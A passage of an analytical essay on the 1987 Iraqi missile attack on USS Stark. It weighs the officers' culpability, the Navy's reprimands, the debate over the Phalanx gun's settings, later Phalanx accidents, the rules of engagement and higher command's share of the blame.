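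Moncrief's failure to notice the aircraft's turn is more open to argument. The U.S. Naval Institute wrote that he gave the aircraft his full attention but was unable to recognise an attack. If so, his best defence at a court-martial would have been the exception for ineptitude, because he was watching and tried to judge what he saw, but judged badly. That defence would have applied much better to the two minutes after 2105 than to the refusal at 2103 or the state of the watch. He was in charge of a room where the main weapons console had no operator and the Phalanx operator had been missing for a quarter of an hour, and he did not need any skill at reading radar tracks to notice that.

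### Gajan

The case against Gajan is that he was in the room and had the authority to intervene, but did not find out whether he needed to. Sharp wrote that Gajan had not informed himself of the tactical situation, and so did not feel that anything was "remiss" in the watch's response. Gajan did not redirect Moncrief or have anyone send for the captain.

Gajan's fault was unusual because he never considered whether to relieve the tactical action officer, though the ship's orders told him to do so if he judged it necessary. If ignorance were a full excuse, an executive officer could avoid this duty by not asking questions. Sharp's criticism makes sense only if Gajan's authority over the watch carried a duty to look at what the watch was doing, at least once he was standing a few feet away.

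In his favour, Gajan had only about five minutes, had come on other business and, according to the Los Angeles Times, had joined the ship only recently. He was not entirely passive either. In a partly censored finding, Sharp described Moncrief agreeing to a suggestion from the senior fire control technician at about 2109. Gajan supported it with the words "Let him know who we are." The suggestion was apparently to lock a radar on to the aircraft, because the technician did so in the same minute. A lieutenant commander was reporting to Bernsen's headquarters when the first missile hit, and this was probably Gajan, who held that rank.

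An official familiar with the investigators' report described Gajan as less directly responsible than the other two, according to Stars and Stripes' *Kelso to decide Stark officers' fate* (1987). The recommendations reflected this, with courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief and a reprimand for Gajan.

### From courts-martial to letters

Crist approved Sharp's findings, opinions and recommendations on 19 June, with some censored exceptions. On the same day Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy, relieved all three officers of their posts. A Navy spokesman attributed the decision to their immediate superiors' "lack of confidence in their performance". Brindel was already due to leave command within weeks, and the Navy had chosen his successor months earlier.

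Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, had to decide whether to order courts-martial. On 27 July he held an admiral's mast, a disciplinary hearing one step short of a court-martial, and gave Brindel and Moncrief letters of reprimand. Neither man attended. *Stark's Captain says probes should have checked others* (Black, 1987) reports that both admitted responsibility in writing for the ship's "lack of readiness" and for inadequate measures to protect her.

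| Officer | Investigators' recommendation | Formal punishment | What happened to his career |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brindel | Court-martial | Letter of reprimand | Retired as a commander |
| Moncrief | Court-martial | Letter of reprimand | Resigned without a pension |
| Gajan | Reprimand | Letter of admonition | Lost his post but could stay in the Navy |

An unnamed Navy officer told Black that a formal reprimand ends an officer's career. Brindel retired at a lower rank because he had been a captain only since January, and the law required three years in a rank before an officer could retire in it. The lower rank was not strictly part of his punishment. Black put his pension at about $24,700 a year, compared with about $31,800 had he retired as a captain. Officials estimated the lifetime loss at more than $100,000. Moncrief had served about eight years and received nothing when he left.

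Kelso sent Gajan's case to a lower level of command. Rear Admiral David Bennett, deputy commander of the Atlantic Fleet's surface force, held a separate mast the same day and gave Gajan a letter of admonition for dereliction of duty, a lesser penalty than a reprimand. The Navy formally removed him from Stark "for cause" and assigned him to a destroyer squadron in Florida. The press reports mention no punishment for the ensign, although Sharp had made him a party too.

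Kelso explained his leniency at unusual length. The Los Angeles Times listed three of his reasons:

- The attack was unexpected and came from a source that the Navy considered unlikely to act in a hostile way.
- Brindel and Moncrief had made heroic efforts to save the ship and her crew.
- Long trials might deepen the grief of the victims' families and put the crew under stress.

Only the first bears on how much the officers were to blame, and it does not fit Sharp's case well. Sharp accused them of ignoring the danger of a careless attack by a friendly country, despite repeated warnings from the force's staff, not of failing to foresee a deliberate one. Kelso could reasonably treat the Iraqis' friendly status as making the mistake more understandable, but that status does not show that the officers had no warning.

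The Navy decorated Gajan and Moncrief for directing the firefighting while it was still investigating what they had failed to do before the missiles hit. Both received the Navy and Marine Corps Medal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed*. Sharp's report dates the awards to 30 May, four days after his hearings opened.

Kelso also reasoned that the Iraqi attack was the direct cause of the deaths and that a trial was unlikely to uncover new facts. The second point is plausible, because the main witnesses had already testified at length. But a court would also have had to decide beyond reasonable doubt whether the conduct amounted to neglect, and defence lawyers could have challenged Sharp's opinions in public.

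Both officers had strong reasons to avoid a court-martial. The maximum confinement for negligent dereliction was only three months, but a general court-martial could have dismissed either man from the service, and dismissal would have cost Brindel his whole pension. The Navy described their departures as voluntary sacrifices to acknowledge accountability, but they look at least as much like the officers' side of a bargain. The written admissions are therefore weaker evidence of guilt than convictions would have been. They are still some evidence, because both men could have contested the charges and chose not to.

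### Whether the Navy punished anyone for the gun's setting

The Navy charged Brindel and Moncrief with dereliction of duty "relating to the readiness of the ship", according to the Los Angeles Times. Black described the charge as negligence in the performance of official duties. Neither the reported charge nor the officers' admissions mention the Phalanx. But a ship's readiness includes the state of its last defence against missiles, so the two men answered for the gun being in standby as well as for the unmanned console, the late warning and the ship's unchanged course.

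A charge against Brindel about the setting alone would have made little sense, because he was not in the room and there is no evidence that he ordered standby that night or knew the gun was in it. If Sharp was right, Brindel's fault was running a ship on which a gun could be left in standby with no operator, and without anyone objecting, while an armed aircraft approached.

Moncrief came closer to being punished for the setting, because he could have changed it. In finding 66, Sharp named him and the senior fire control technician as the two men who had not switched the gun to manual. No public account records any punishment for the technician. If leaving the gun in standby had been an offence in itself, the Navy would at least have had to explain why it punished only one of them. But an officer in charge of a watch has much wider duties than a technician, and Moncrief admitted neglecting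 those wider duties.

Sharp referred to manual mode in that finding, so his criticism was that nobody had taken the first step out of standby. In the findings that the Navy has released, he did not fault anyone for failing to select automatic. According to the Los Angeles Times, the House staff's criticism involving the Phalanx was that the crew had not turned the ship so that the gun could fire. The U.S. Naval Institute did write, in May 1988, that Moncrief should have put the gun on automatic when the aircraft turned, but by then he had already agreed to leave the Navy.

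In the released summary, Sharp's sentence about the gun breaks off just after he describes it as still in standby, and one of the censored opinions may deal with the setting directly. But the journalists who read the fuller version in October 1987 quoted him on leadership, collapse and unmanned systems, and not on automatic mode. If someone had switched the gun to manual at 2107 and changed nothing else, Sharp would have had one fewer failure to list, but the charge of unreadiness would still have applied.

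## The case for keeping the gun off automatic

Brindel and at least one prominent commentator thought that putting the Phalanx in automatic mode would itself have been a mistake. Their argument was serious, because a gun that fires by itself can kill the wrong people, and the Gulf in 1987 was full of aircraft that the United States did not want to shoot down.

### The danger to friendly aircraft

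At his press conference on 20 May 1987, Brindel said his crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, the Los Angeles Times reported. A later Los Angeles Times report also cited concern about other ships in the crowded Gulf.

The captain had reason to worry about automatic mode, because the gun cannot distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and none had ever attacked one. Selecting automatic whenever an Iraqi aircraft approached would have repeatedly put harmless pilots at risk to guard against a kind of attack that had not yet happened. He also could not count on the pilots to keep clear, since they followed no identification procedure.

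The only drawback of manual mode seems to be the moment an operator takes to give the order to fire. Accepting that delay in return for a human check is reasonable, but only if the operator is at the console and paying attention, because he may have just a few seconds to act.

Brindel also knew that the gun had an unrepaired fault, which might well make a captain hesitate to let it choose its own targets. He does not seem to have given this reason in public. Doing so would have meant admitting that the gun was unreliable when he was telling reporters that the ship's defences were fully operational.

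The risk of the gun shooting down a friendly aircraft was smallest with the one that attacked. At 2102 the watch expected it to pass within four nautical miles of the ship, and the Phalanx opens fire at about two. If the pilot had held his course, he would probably have stayed out of the gun's range. The expected distance fell to almost nothing only when he turned toward Stark, and that turn was also the best reason to get the gun ready. He was still about 10 miles away when the first missile hit.

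### Filtering by speed

Within days, an industry source questioned Brindel's reasoning, telling the Los Angeles Times that in any mode a crew could program the gun to look only for certain things, such as something moving at "the speed of a rocket". This fairly describes the gun's adjustable speed test. If the crew set the lower limit high enough, the gun should ignore helicopters, patrol planes and anything else much slower than a missile.

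The filter is less useful against fast jets, because a fighter can easily match an Exocet's speed of about 520 knots. A friendly pilot heading straight for the ship at that speed would pass the gun's tests just as a missile would. But pilots often fly more slowly. By Sharp's figures, the aircraft that attacked Stark covered about 22 nautical miles in the four minutes before the first hit, an average of roughly 340 knots. Even if his times are off by a minute, the aircraft was flying more slowly than its missiles, so a suitable minimum speed could probably have excluded it without excluding them.

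The source answered the worry about slow aircraft well and the worry about fast ones only partly. Both answers depend on the crew setting the limits correctly and the gun working within them. Pentagon officials refused to discuss with the newspaper whether Stark's gun was in manual because the crew could not program it to distinguish between targets. No such problem appears in Sharp's released findings.

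### Summers's defence of Brindel

Harry Summers made the most forceful defence of the manual setting in *Stark Tragedy*, his newspaper commentary of 24 May. Summers was a retired Army colonel who had written a critical study of American strategy in Vietnam. He followed the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that a critic should judge a commander by what the commander knew, not by the outcome. Summers thought that, by this standard, Brindel was right to keep the gun in "remote-manual" and would have been "derelict" to put it in automatic, because this would have increased the chances of shooting down friendly aircraft.

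Summers wrote that by all accounts the gun could have destroyed the Exocets. So he was prepared to say that automatic mode might have saved the 37 men, but that Brindel would still have been wrong to select it because nobody could have known beforehand that the crew would need it.

In support, Summers pointed out that nobody had attacked an American warship in the Gulf in all the years of the Middle East Force, and that Iraqi and Iranian pilots who locked their radars on to American ships had always veered off after a warning. He added that even if the crew had picked up the missiles on radar, Brindel would have had only about 60 seconds to accept that this time was different, alert his crew and switch the gun to automatic. He asked readers to imagine a burglar alarm going off at home and to see how much they could do in a minute.

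Clausewitz's standard is a good one, but Summers applied it a week after the attack, before he could find out what Brindel had known. He wrote that Brindel had "absolutely no reason to suspect" that the pattern would change. That is hard to reconcile with the findings the U.S. Navy later released. On 14 May the force's headquarters told its ships to expect more Iraqi attack flights in the central Gulf over the next two weeks. Two days later it sent an advisory highlighting the possibility of an indiscriminate attack. Stark received both messages before the evening of the 17th.

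The pattern was also less reassuring than Summers thought. The pilots he described had veered off after American crews warned them, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what an unwarned pilot would do. Summers believed that Stark's crew had warned this pilot too, but they did not call the pilot until the first missile was in the air.

Summers's 60 seconds is a fair estimate of how long a crew has once missiles are on their way. But Stark's crew had known about the aircraft for more than an hour, and its pilot turned toward the ship about four minutes before the first hit. The crew could have prepared the gun at any time in that hour without first concluding that an attack was likely.

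He also cited no specific rule against automatic mode, so "derelict" was his own judgement, not a finding about Brindel's orders. In July, the Navy punished Brindel for dereliction in keeping his ship ready, which is nearly the opposite fault.

### Manual mode needs an operator

The larger problem for Summers is that he was defending the use of manual mode, but Sharp found that the gun had been in standby throughout. Summers had accepted that it was in manual, as most people did that week. Fear of hitting friendly aircraft is a reason to choose manual over automatic, but not to choose standby over manual, because the gun does not fire by itself in standby or manual. Sharp's criticism was that nobody had put the gun in manual, the setting Summers thought correct. The two men disagreed much more about Brindel than about how to set a Phalanx.

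Stark's operator was missing from the panel, which is even harder to explain as restraint. In manual, the gun cannot engage a missile with nobody at the panel, so a captain who distrusts the automatic setting has more need of an operator than a captain who trusts it.

Brindel himself treated the technician's absence as a failure. Navy Matters' *USS Stark Lessons* (2025), a blog post based mainly on Jeffrey Levinson and Randy Edwards's book *Missile Inbound* (1997), reports his testimony that it was a major contributing factor. Brindel also claimed not to know that his crew commonly left the combat information centre without a qualified replacement. If that is true, the absence reflected a bad habit on the watch, and he had not accepted it as a way to protect friendly aircraft.

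According to the same post, the officers testified they had left the gun in manual to avoid shooting down the aircraft by accident. The post also gives the gun's setting as standby. These statements are compatible if the officers wrongly believed the gun was in manual. In that case, their concern for friendly aircraft was genuine and explains why they meant to use manual, but it would not excuse their failure to check the setting or to notice that nobody was there to fire the gun.

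### Brindel's story about an Iranian airliner

A year later Brindel gave another reason for restraint. The Miami Herald interviewed him on 4 July 1988, the day after the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and published its story the next day. In the version that Time reprints, he said an American warship had earlier come dangerously close to shooting down an Iranian 747 carrying pilgrims to Mecca. An AWACS plane had passed false information to the captain of a ship in the airliner's path. Brindel said that every American captain in the Gulf had this near-disaster drilled into him, and that top defence officials urged extreme restraint before using force against unknown aircraft.

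The story is poorly supported. Brindel thought the incident happened in 1985 but was not sure, he did not remember which ship was involved, and Navy officials could not immediately confirm it. He also had an obvious interest in telling it that day, when another captain was in the news for firing at the wrong aircraft. The story could still be true, and it fits the U.S. Naval Institute's description of a force that, before 17 May, worried mainly about mines and "political incidents".

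Even if the story is accurate, it has little to do with the Phalanx. Brindel was explaining why he had not fired at an aircraft, and the published account does not mention the gun or its settings. An airliner cruises several miles up, well beyond the gun's reach, so the captain in the story was presumably close to firing a missile.

The mistake in the story also differed from anything that happened on Stark. The other captain nearly killed a planeload of pilgrims because the AWACS crew had misinformed him. On 17 May the AWACS crew correctly reported an Iraqi military aircraft, and Stark's watch believed them. The watch didn't consider whether to shoot, because they expected the aircraft to fly past.

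If anything, restraint toward aircraft makes a gun like the Phalanx more important. One official told the Los Angeles Times that American weapons "are not designed for peacetime", because in a war a crew would destroy the aircraft before the pilot could fire. A captain who feels unable to do that has to let the aircraft come within missile range, so he has more reason to keep his last defence against missiles ready, at least in manual.

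### The opposite view

The unnamed blogger at Navy Matters thinks the normal setting should have been the reverse, with the gun always in automatic in a war zone and switched to manual only when a verified friendly aircraft has permission to approach. If saving a billion-dollar ship sometimes means losing a friendly aircraft and its pilot through the pilot's own stupidity, the blogger writes, "so be it". The blogger argues that such losses would soon teach pilots to be more careful.

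The blogger also thinks that the officers misunderstood their own gun, since a weapon with a range of about 1,500 yards could not have hit an aircraft 15 or 20 miles away. This is a good objection to the claim that the watch left the gun off automatic to protect this particular aircraft, but not to Brindel's more general reason, which concerned low-flying aircraft that might come close.

A permanent automatic setting makes most sense for a navy that is at war and controls the air around its ships. The United States was not at war with Iraq or Iran, and it could not make Iraqi pilots ask permission to approach when they did not even identify themselves. Under the blogger's rule, the gun would have stayed in automatic through almost every Iraqi flight. If it had shot down an Iraqi aircraft, the Navy would have killed a pilot from a country that was almost an ally, and it could not reasonably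 have expected Iraq's government to accept his death as a useful lesson for other pilots.

The U.S. Naval Institute held that Moncrief should have put the gun in automatic when the aircraft turned toward the ship. This position is easier to defend, because the gun would have been in automatic for only minutes at a time, when a pilot was already flying at the ship. But it depends on someone noticing the turn, and nobody on Stark did for about two minutes.

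This suggests a better argument for a permanent automatic setting than the blogger's. A captain who doubts that his watch will recognise an attack might prefer a gun that does not depend on them. But an inattentive watch is also more likely to forget to switch the gun to manual when a friendly helicopter comes in to land.

### Later accidents with the Phalanx

Three later accidents help test whether Brindel's fear was realistic. The only one with a reported death is the least well documented. According to commonly repeated accounts, USS El Paso fired her Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the American east coast in October 1989. The gun hit the drone, then fired again as the wreckage fell toward the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The second burst suggests the gun was in automatic mode, since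 it can treat falling wreckage as something still approaching the ship. But without an official account, the mode, the cause and whether the Navy blamed anyone are uncertain.

The evidence for the second accident is better. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. USS Jarrett, a frigate of the same class as Stark, was two or three miles away with her Phalanx in automatic. Missouri fired chaff to defend against a missile, and Jarrett's gun shot at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. One passed through a thin bulkhead and an empty guest berth, but nobody was hurt. The department attributed the burst to a malfunction and named nobody as at fault.

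The department connects the accident with an engagement in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the accident later the same day, after Gloucester had left. In that version, Jarrett's gun fired during a false alarm, after the crew of another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably on its way.

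In either version, the accident weakens the industry source's reply to Brindel. Chaff soon slows and drifts with the wind, so a gun meant to fire at objects moving at missile speed should have ignored it. That may be why the department called the burst a malfunction. A captain who relies on a speed limit to protect friendly aircraft also needs the gun to apply it correctly every time.

The third accident did destroy a friendly aircraft. On 4 June 1996, in an exercise some 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, an American A-6 attack plane was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the ship's Phalanx hit the plane instead and set its engines on fire. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face, and the other man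 had only grazes.

On the first day, a Japanese navy official suggested that mechanical trouble might have been the cause, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996). The Japanese inquiry later blamed the gunnery officer and the captain. It concluded that the gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). None of these reports gives the gun's mode.

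The Virginian-Pilot reported that, before the inquiry, Japanese defence officials had said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane. This resembles what the industry source said about Stark, but a speed limit could not have helped, because a plane and the target it tows fly at the same speed. The crew had to tell them apart by position. American officials said the target was about two and a half miles behind the plane, while a Japanese official put the distance at only 100 metres. If the American figure is right, the crew's mistake is much harder to excuse.

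Brindel feared that a gun left in automatic on patrol would shoot down a friendly aircraft, and none of these accidents quite fits that description. The one aircraft was lost after an officer ordered the gun to fire, so having a person make the decision did not prevent the mistake. His worry about other ships has more support, since stray rounds hit Missouri and reportedly Iwo Jima. But Stark was alone on her picket station on 17 May, so the risk to other ships was a weak reason to keep her gun off automatic.

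Three accidents are also too few to show how dangerous automatic mode was. There may have been so few because the gun rarely made mistakes, or because captains seldom left it in automatic when friendly aircraft or ships were nearby, as Brindel said was normal on Stark.

Brindel could not have known in 1987 about later accidents, so by Clausewitz's standard they cannot count in his favour. Nor can the 37 deaths by themselves count against his choice of manual mode. But he could have known that the gun did not distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. That was a good enough reason to keep it in manual, as long as he also made sure that someone was there to fire it.

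## What the orders required, and whether superiors share the blame

If Brindel's orders specified the Phalanx's setting, it was not up to him to decide how the presence of friendly aircraft should affect it. The orders also affect how much responsibility his superiors share, since they issued the orders, briefed Stark's officers on them and were following the same aircraft that evening.

### The rules of engagement

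The force's rules of engagement were in a standing operation order and a message of 21 August 1986. Sharp quoted nine passages from them. In the copy the Department of the Navy released, censors blacked out two of these completely and cut words from others, but a ship's basic duties are still clear.

One passage in the rules gave a commander not only the right but "the responsibility to take all possible measures and precautions to protect his unit". Under another, neither the rules nor any gap in them should stop him from defending his ship against an attack or the imminent threat of one. Any force he used had to be necessary and proportional. The last passage reads, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

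Other passages laid out a sequence of steps. The crew first had to ask a potentially hostile aircraft by radio who it was and what it intended, and repeat the question until they got a satisfactory answer or had reason to give a warning. They had to give the warning in any of three situations:

- The pilot did not reply and kept approaching.
- He gave only his identity, and his intentions were unclear or looked hostile.
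- He said he was harmless but then manoeuvred in a threatening way.

The prescribed warning told a pilot that he was "standing into danger" and might face American defensive measures, and asked him to change course. If he ignored the radio, the crew had to attract his attention another way. The rules also stated, "Do not stop after just one step," but censors removed the list of further steps.

Stark's crew did not go beyond the first step. Sharp described their second radio call as a warning, but the petty officer who made it only asked the pilot to identify himself and state his intentions, and nobody told the pilot he was in danger.

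The U.S. Naval Institute accepted that Brindel could have encouraged his watch to act earlier and more strenuously, but objected that "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." This is a good point about opening fire, because a captain who may shoot at a threatening aircraft still has to decide whether it is threatening, and Brindel's superiors plainly did not want him to shoot down an Iraqi aircraft by mistake. The objection is weak when applied to the radio call, since the rules required crews to ask potentially hostile aircraft to identify themselves.

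The petty officer in charge of the air picture evidently thought the warning procedure applied to this aircraft, because he asked to send the standard warning and prepared to take notes for the report that followed such warnings. He had also entered the aircraft in the ship's computer as unknown. A lawyer for Moncrief might have replied that it was not potentially hostile. According to the Pentagon account in the Los Angeles Times (1987), the AWACS crew had reported it as "unidentified, assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi", and Stark's crew told Bernsen's headquarters that it was an Iraqi F-1. But knowing an aircraft's nationality did not exempt a crew from warning it, because the prescribed warning had a place for the aircraft's identity.

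The uncensored passages do not give a distance at which the crew had to make the first call, so Moncrief's "No, wait" at 43 miles may not have broken the rules by itself. But the pilot had already fired by the time Moncrief allowed the call.

In a 1989 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Colonel Hays Parks similarly attributed the attack's success to a failure to follow prescribed procedures, not to a failure of the rules of engagement. Parks was the head of international law in the Army's legal office and had helped to write rules of engagement for more than a decade. His opinion carries some weight because he was outside Stark's chain of command, but he relied on the public versions of the Navy and House reports and had no new evidence.

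### Orders about the Phalanx

The uncensored rules don't mention the Phalanx or the setting of any weapon. They cover when a captain may use force and whom he must first try to warn. In manual mode the Phalanx uses no force until an operator fires it, so Brindel needed no special permission to switch it from standby to manual.

Automatic mode is a little different, because a captain who selects it approves in advance whatever the gun then shoots at, and an admiral might reasonably want a say in that. Some specialists thought that rules of engagement should not restrict how crews operate particular systems, but Parks replied that commanders in the field often used them that way. One of his examples was a ban on dropping a certain munition along a line of attack parallel to friendly troops. An order from Bernsen about the Phalanx would not have been unusual, and Sharp could have quoted it in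 a passage that is now blacked out.

On the day after the attack, Pentagon officials did not say whether the rules called for automatic mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ship Deaths at 28; Iraq, Iran Warned*. Brindel's own statements suggest that no order forbade it. When he explained the manual setting to reporters two days later, he presented it as his own decision, the Los Angeles Times reported. If Bernsen had forbidden automatic mode, Brindel would have had an excellent defence, but he is not reported to have used it. Sharp's released findings also do not accuse Brindel of disobeying an order to use automatic mode.

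Without an order from Brindel's superiors, the choice of setting was his or, in his absence, Moncrief's or Gajan's. The released findings mention no instruction requiring the watch to ask Brindel before changing the setting.

The duty to take "all possible measures" makes more sense as a duty to take the precautions that the situation called for than as a literal requirement. Taken literally, it would have required the crew to keep the gun in automatic and stay at general quarters around the clock, which nobody could do for months. On the less literal reading, Brindel could choose between manual and automatic, but he would have had much more trouble justifying standby on an evening when he knew that an armed aircraft was flying an attack profile toward him.

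### Yellow or White

Condition III was the closest thing to an order about the Phalanx. It required the crew to man all the ship's weapons, as the U.S. Naval Institute noted, so someone should have been at the panel whatever mode the gun was in.

There are limits to what the confusion over warning levels can explain. Brindel thought the ship was in Yellow, but Moncrief and two of his men thought it was in White, so the ensign had not started up the weapons control console. However, no released finding suggests that the Phalanx needed an operator only in Yellow. If Condition III required all weapons to be manned, leaving the Phalanx operator's seat empty breached it at either level.

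Sharp recorded what each man believed, but his released findings do not establish which level was in force. If Brindel had ordered Yellow, the order did not reach three of the men who most needed it, and some of the fault may lie with whoever was supposed to pass it on. If he had not, he was wrong about the state of his own ship. Nothing in the released findings suggests that his superiors at Bernsen's headquarters caused the confusion.

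The confusion makes Brindel's departure from the bridge at 2057 a little easier to understand, because he thought the ship was more ready than it was. The Phalanx operator had not yet left when Brindel last visited the combat information centre, at 2015. But a captain who relies on an order needs a way to check whether his crew are following it, and Brindel apparently had none that worked.

### What Coontz did

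Three days before the attack, the crew of USS Coontz, operating under the same admiral and rules, hailed an Iraqi Mirage. While they waited for an answer, they turned their ship, loaded a missile and armed their chaff launcher.

If Moncrief had allowed the radio call at 43 miles, Stark would have hailed its aircraft slightly earlier than Coontz did. The crews differed more in how they prepared. Coontz's crew got ready in case the pilot did not answer or turned toward them. On Stark, nobody in the combat information centre began preparing a weapon until about 2107, when the first missile was on its way.

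None of Coontz's preparations could have hurt a friendly pilot, and her crew could have reversed them all within minutes, so concern about shooting down an Iraqi by mistake was no reason for Stark's crew to omit them. The U.S. Naval Institute's account of Coontz does not mention a Phalanx in any mode. Coontz's crew made the ship much readier without having to decide whether to let a gun fire automatically.

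The institute also suggested locking a fire-control radar on to the aircraft as it turned. It argued that a pilot who had missed the radio call could not have ignored a lock-on. This would have carried some risk, because a pilot might take it as the start of an attack.

The precautions may not have protected Coontz, since the Iraqi pilot would probably have flown past anyway, as pilots on earlier flights had. Coontz's actions are good evidence of what a careful crew could do under the rules, but not of what would have happened if Stark's crew had taken the same precautions.

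Coontz was also only one ship, and its crew may have been unusually alert. Other crews in the force may have behaved more like Stark's. If most did, the problem would have extended across Bernsen's command, and it would be less fair to treat Stark as an exception. Sharp's released findings do not describe how other crews usually handled such flights.

### The case against higher command

After the Navy announced his punishment, Brindel told the San Diego Union that the investigation "didn't go high enough". The Los Angeles Times reported that he was disappointed that the military had blamed him without scrutinising his superiors, but that he declined to say more apart from his complaint about the engine tests.

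In a commentary a week after the attack, Harry Summers wrote that any blame lay "farther up the chain of command". He accused the commander of the Seventh Fleet, in Japan, of letting the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk leave before her replacement, Constellation, was on station. This left the ships in the Gulf without air cover, although most attacks on shipping there came from the air.

It is not clear that he had the right commander. Crist, the head of Central Command, appointed Sharp and received his report, which suggests that Stark's operational chain of command ran through Crist. American fighters may not have helped much either. Their pilots would have met an aircraft that the AWACS crew had called friendly, and would have been no more likely than Moncrief to assume that it was about to attack. But they might have flown close enough for the Iraqi pilot to realise that Americans were nearby.

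Summers's broader complaint was that Washington had sent about seven small warships as a signal, too few to frighten anyone, and had not rethought the rules of engagement even after attacks on more than 200 ships. A larger force might well have made Iraqi commanders more careful, but it would have done little to deter a pilot who apparently did not know whom he was attacking.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Bernsen's two main worries before the attack were mines and "political incidents", such as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Stark's officers were new to the Gulf and adopted the outlook of crews who had been there longer. They believed the United States was in control and that the AWACS planes could track everything in the air. The institute suggested that the Middle East Force's first briefing may have encouraged a general restraint that made a threat harder to recognise.

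The same article also says that the Navy sent frigates of Stark's class to the Gulf because it considered air attack the most likely threat, which is evidence against this picture. Bernsen's staff kept warning about aircraft, which makes it less likely that officers in the Gulf had grown used to them while only planners at home still worried.

At the first briefing, in Djibouti on 28 February, the briefers warned Stark's officers of indiscriminate attacks and explained how to recognise an Iraqi ship attack profile. They repeated the warning in the week such an attack happened. They had identified the right danger, so it is hard to blame the briefings for the watch's failure to take it seriously.

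The superiors' conduct on the night is more open to criticism. At about 2058 Bernsen's headquarters asked every ship in the force whether it had any radar contact or other trace of the current Iraqi "ship attack profile", and gave the track number. About six minutes later the staff asked Stark about it directly. According to the released findings, they did not then tell the crew to warn the pilot or prepare any weapons. They too seem to have regarded the aircraft as something to track.

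In their defence, the admiral's staff could not see into Stark's combat information centre, and had no reason to think that the Phalanx operator was missing or that nobody had hailed the aircraft. The rules made the captain responsible for protecting his ship, and the staff could not tell every crew when to use the radio. But if officers at headquarters were as calm about the flight as Moncrief was, his attitude was less unusual than Sharp's summary suggests.

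Some senior officers in Washington seem to have been less wary than Brindel. On the day after the attack, Lieutenant General Richard Burpee, the director of operations for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters, "We had no reason to believe there was hostile intent from Iraq." He also said that Iraqi warplanes rarely flew so far south, according to the Los Angeles Times. Brindel had told Moncrief the opposite about an hour before the attack. Brindel could not claim that his superiors had left him uninformed, since he apparently knew more about the recent flights than Burpee did.

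The U.S. Naval Institute put much of the blame on peacetime habits, arguing that a navy at peace promotes cautious officers over aggressive ones and that American society prefers it that way. This does not easily explain why the officers of USS Coontz, who came from the same navy, had no trouble preparing for an attack. If peacetime culture was the cause, it affected some crews much more than others, and the most obvious reason for the difference is the captain and his officers.

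### Who examined the superiors

Brindel was right that the formal investigation concentrated on his ship. Crist, whose command included Bernsen's force, had chosen the investigator, and all four parties to the investigation were officers on Stark. Members of Bernsen's staff apparently testified, but only as witnesses, not as parties.

Sharp did consider the command above the ship to some extent. In his endorsement of the report, Crist promised to carry out three of Sharp's recommendations and left Bernsen to decide how often to apply another. Sharp must therefore have proposed some changes at Crist's and Bernsen's level, although the censors removed the details. The released text contains no accusation of neglect against either man, and the recommendations don't amount to one.

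On 23 July Admiral Trost, the head of the Navy, wrote that the report's focus was "correctly on STARK itself". He added that the larger questions about the best chain of command for the Middle East Force were "being examined separately". The released text gives no reason for his view, but a plausible one is that Stark had adequate warnings, rules and weapons, and the failures that left the ship undefended happened on board.

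The separate review, as Trost described it, does not answer Brindel's complaint, because it concerned how to organise the command, not whether Bernsen, Crist or anyone else had neglected a duty. Its conclusions do not appear in the Navy's published papers on the attack. Kelso probably did not have the results when he punished Brindel and Moncrief, only four days after Trost wrote.

The Navy reorganised command in the Gulf over the following months, but not obviously because of Stark. In August, Pacific Fleet commander Admiral James Lyons argued that the Navy should keep control of all Middle East Force ships. Control of the tanker escorts went to Central Command instead, and Navy sources told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that Lyons had to retire because of the dispute. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, a single officer later commanded both the Middle East Force and a new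 joint task force responsible for the Gulf and the waters outside it, the first time that one person had been in charge of all American operations there.

Parks thought that rivalry among the commands had strongly influenced the rules for the Gulf. That is a reasonable criticism of the admirals and generals involved, but nobody has connected the rivalry to a particular mistake on 17 May. For example, a clearer chain of command would not have prevented the Phalanx operator's absence from his seat.

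Naval officials had argued that a captain answers for everything that happens on his ship. By the same principle, Bernsen and Crist answered for everything in their commands, including the loss of 37 men. But a charge of dereliction against either man would have required evidence that he had neglected a specific duty, and the released evidence does not clearly identify one. The best candidate is the failure of Bernsen's headquarters to ask whether Stark had warned the aircraft. Even if that was neglect, it would not have excused Brindel or Moncrief, because the rules made protecting the ship the captain's duty.

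### How the rules changed

President Reagan put American ships in the Gulf on higher alert the day after the attack. The Reagan Library (1987) records that his administration notified Iran and Iraq that American forces would fire on any of their aircraft flying in a pattern that indicated hostile intent, unless the pilots gave adequate notice of their intentions. This shifted some of the burden to the pilots, who now risked being shot down if they stayed silent, whereas the earlier rules had required a ship's crew to make contact first.

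Rear Admiral David Rogers, who led the American team in Baghdad, said in late May that the United States and Iraq had reached a preliminary agreement on measures to prevent another such attack. He could not rule out further accidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Agrees to Steps to Prevent New Mishap, U.S. Admiral Says* (1987).

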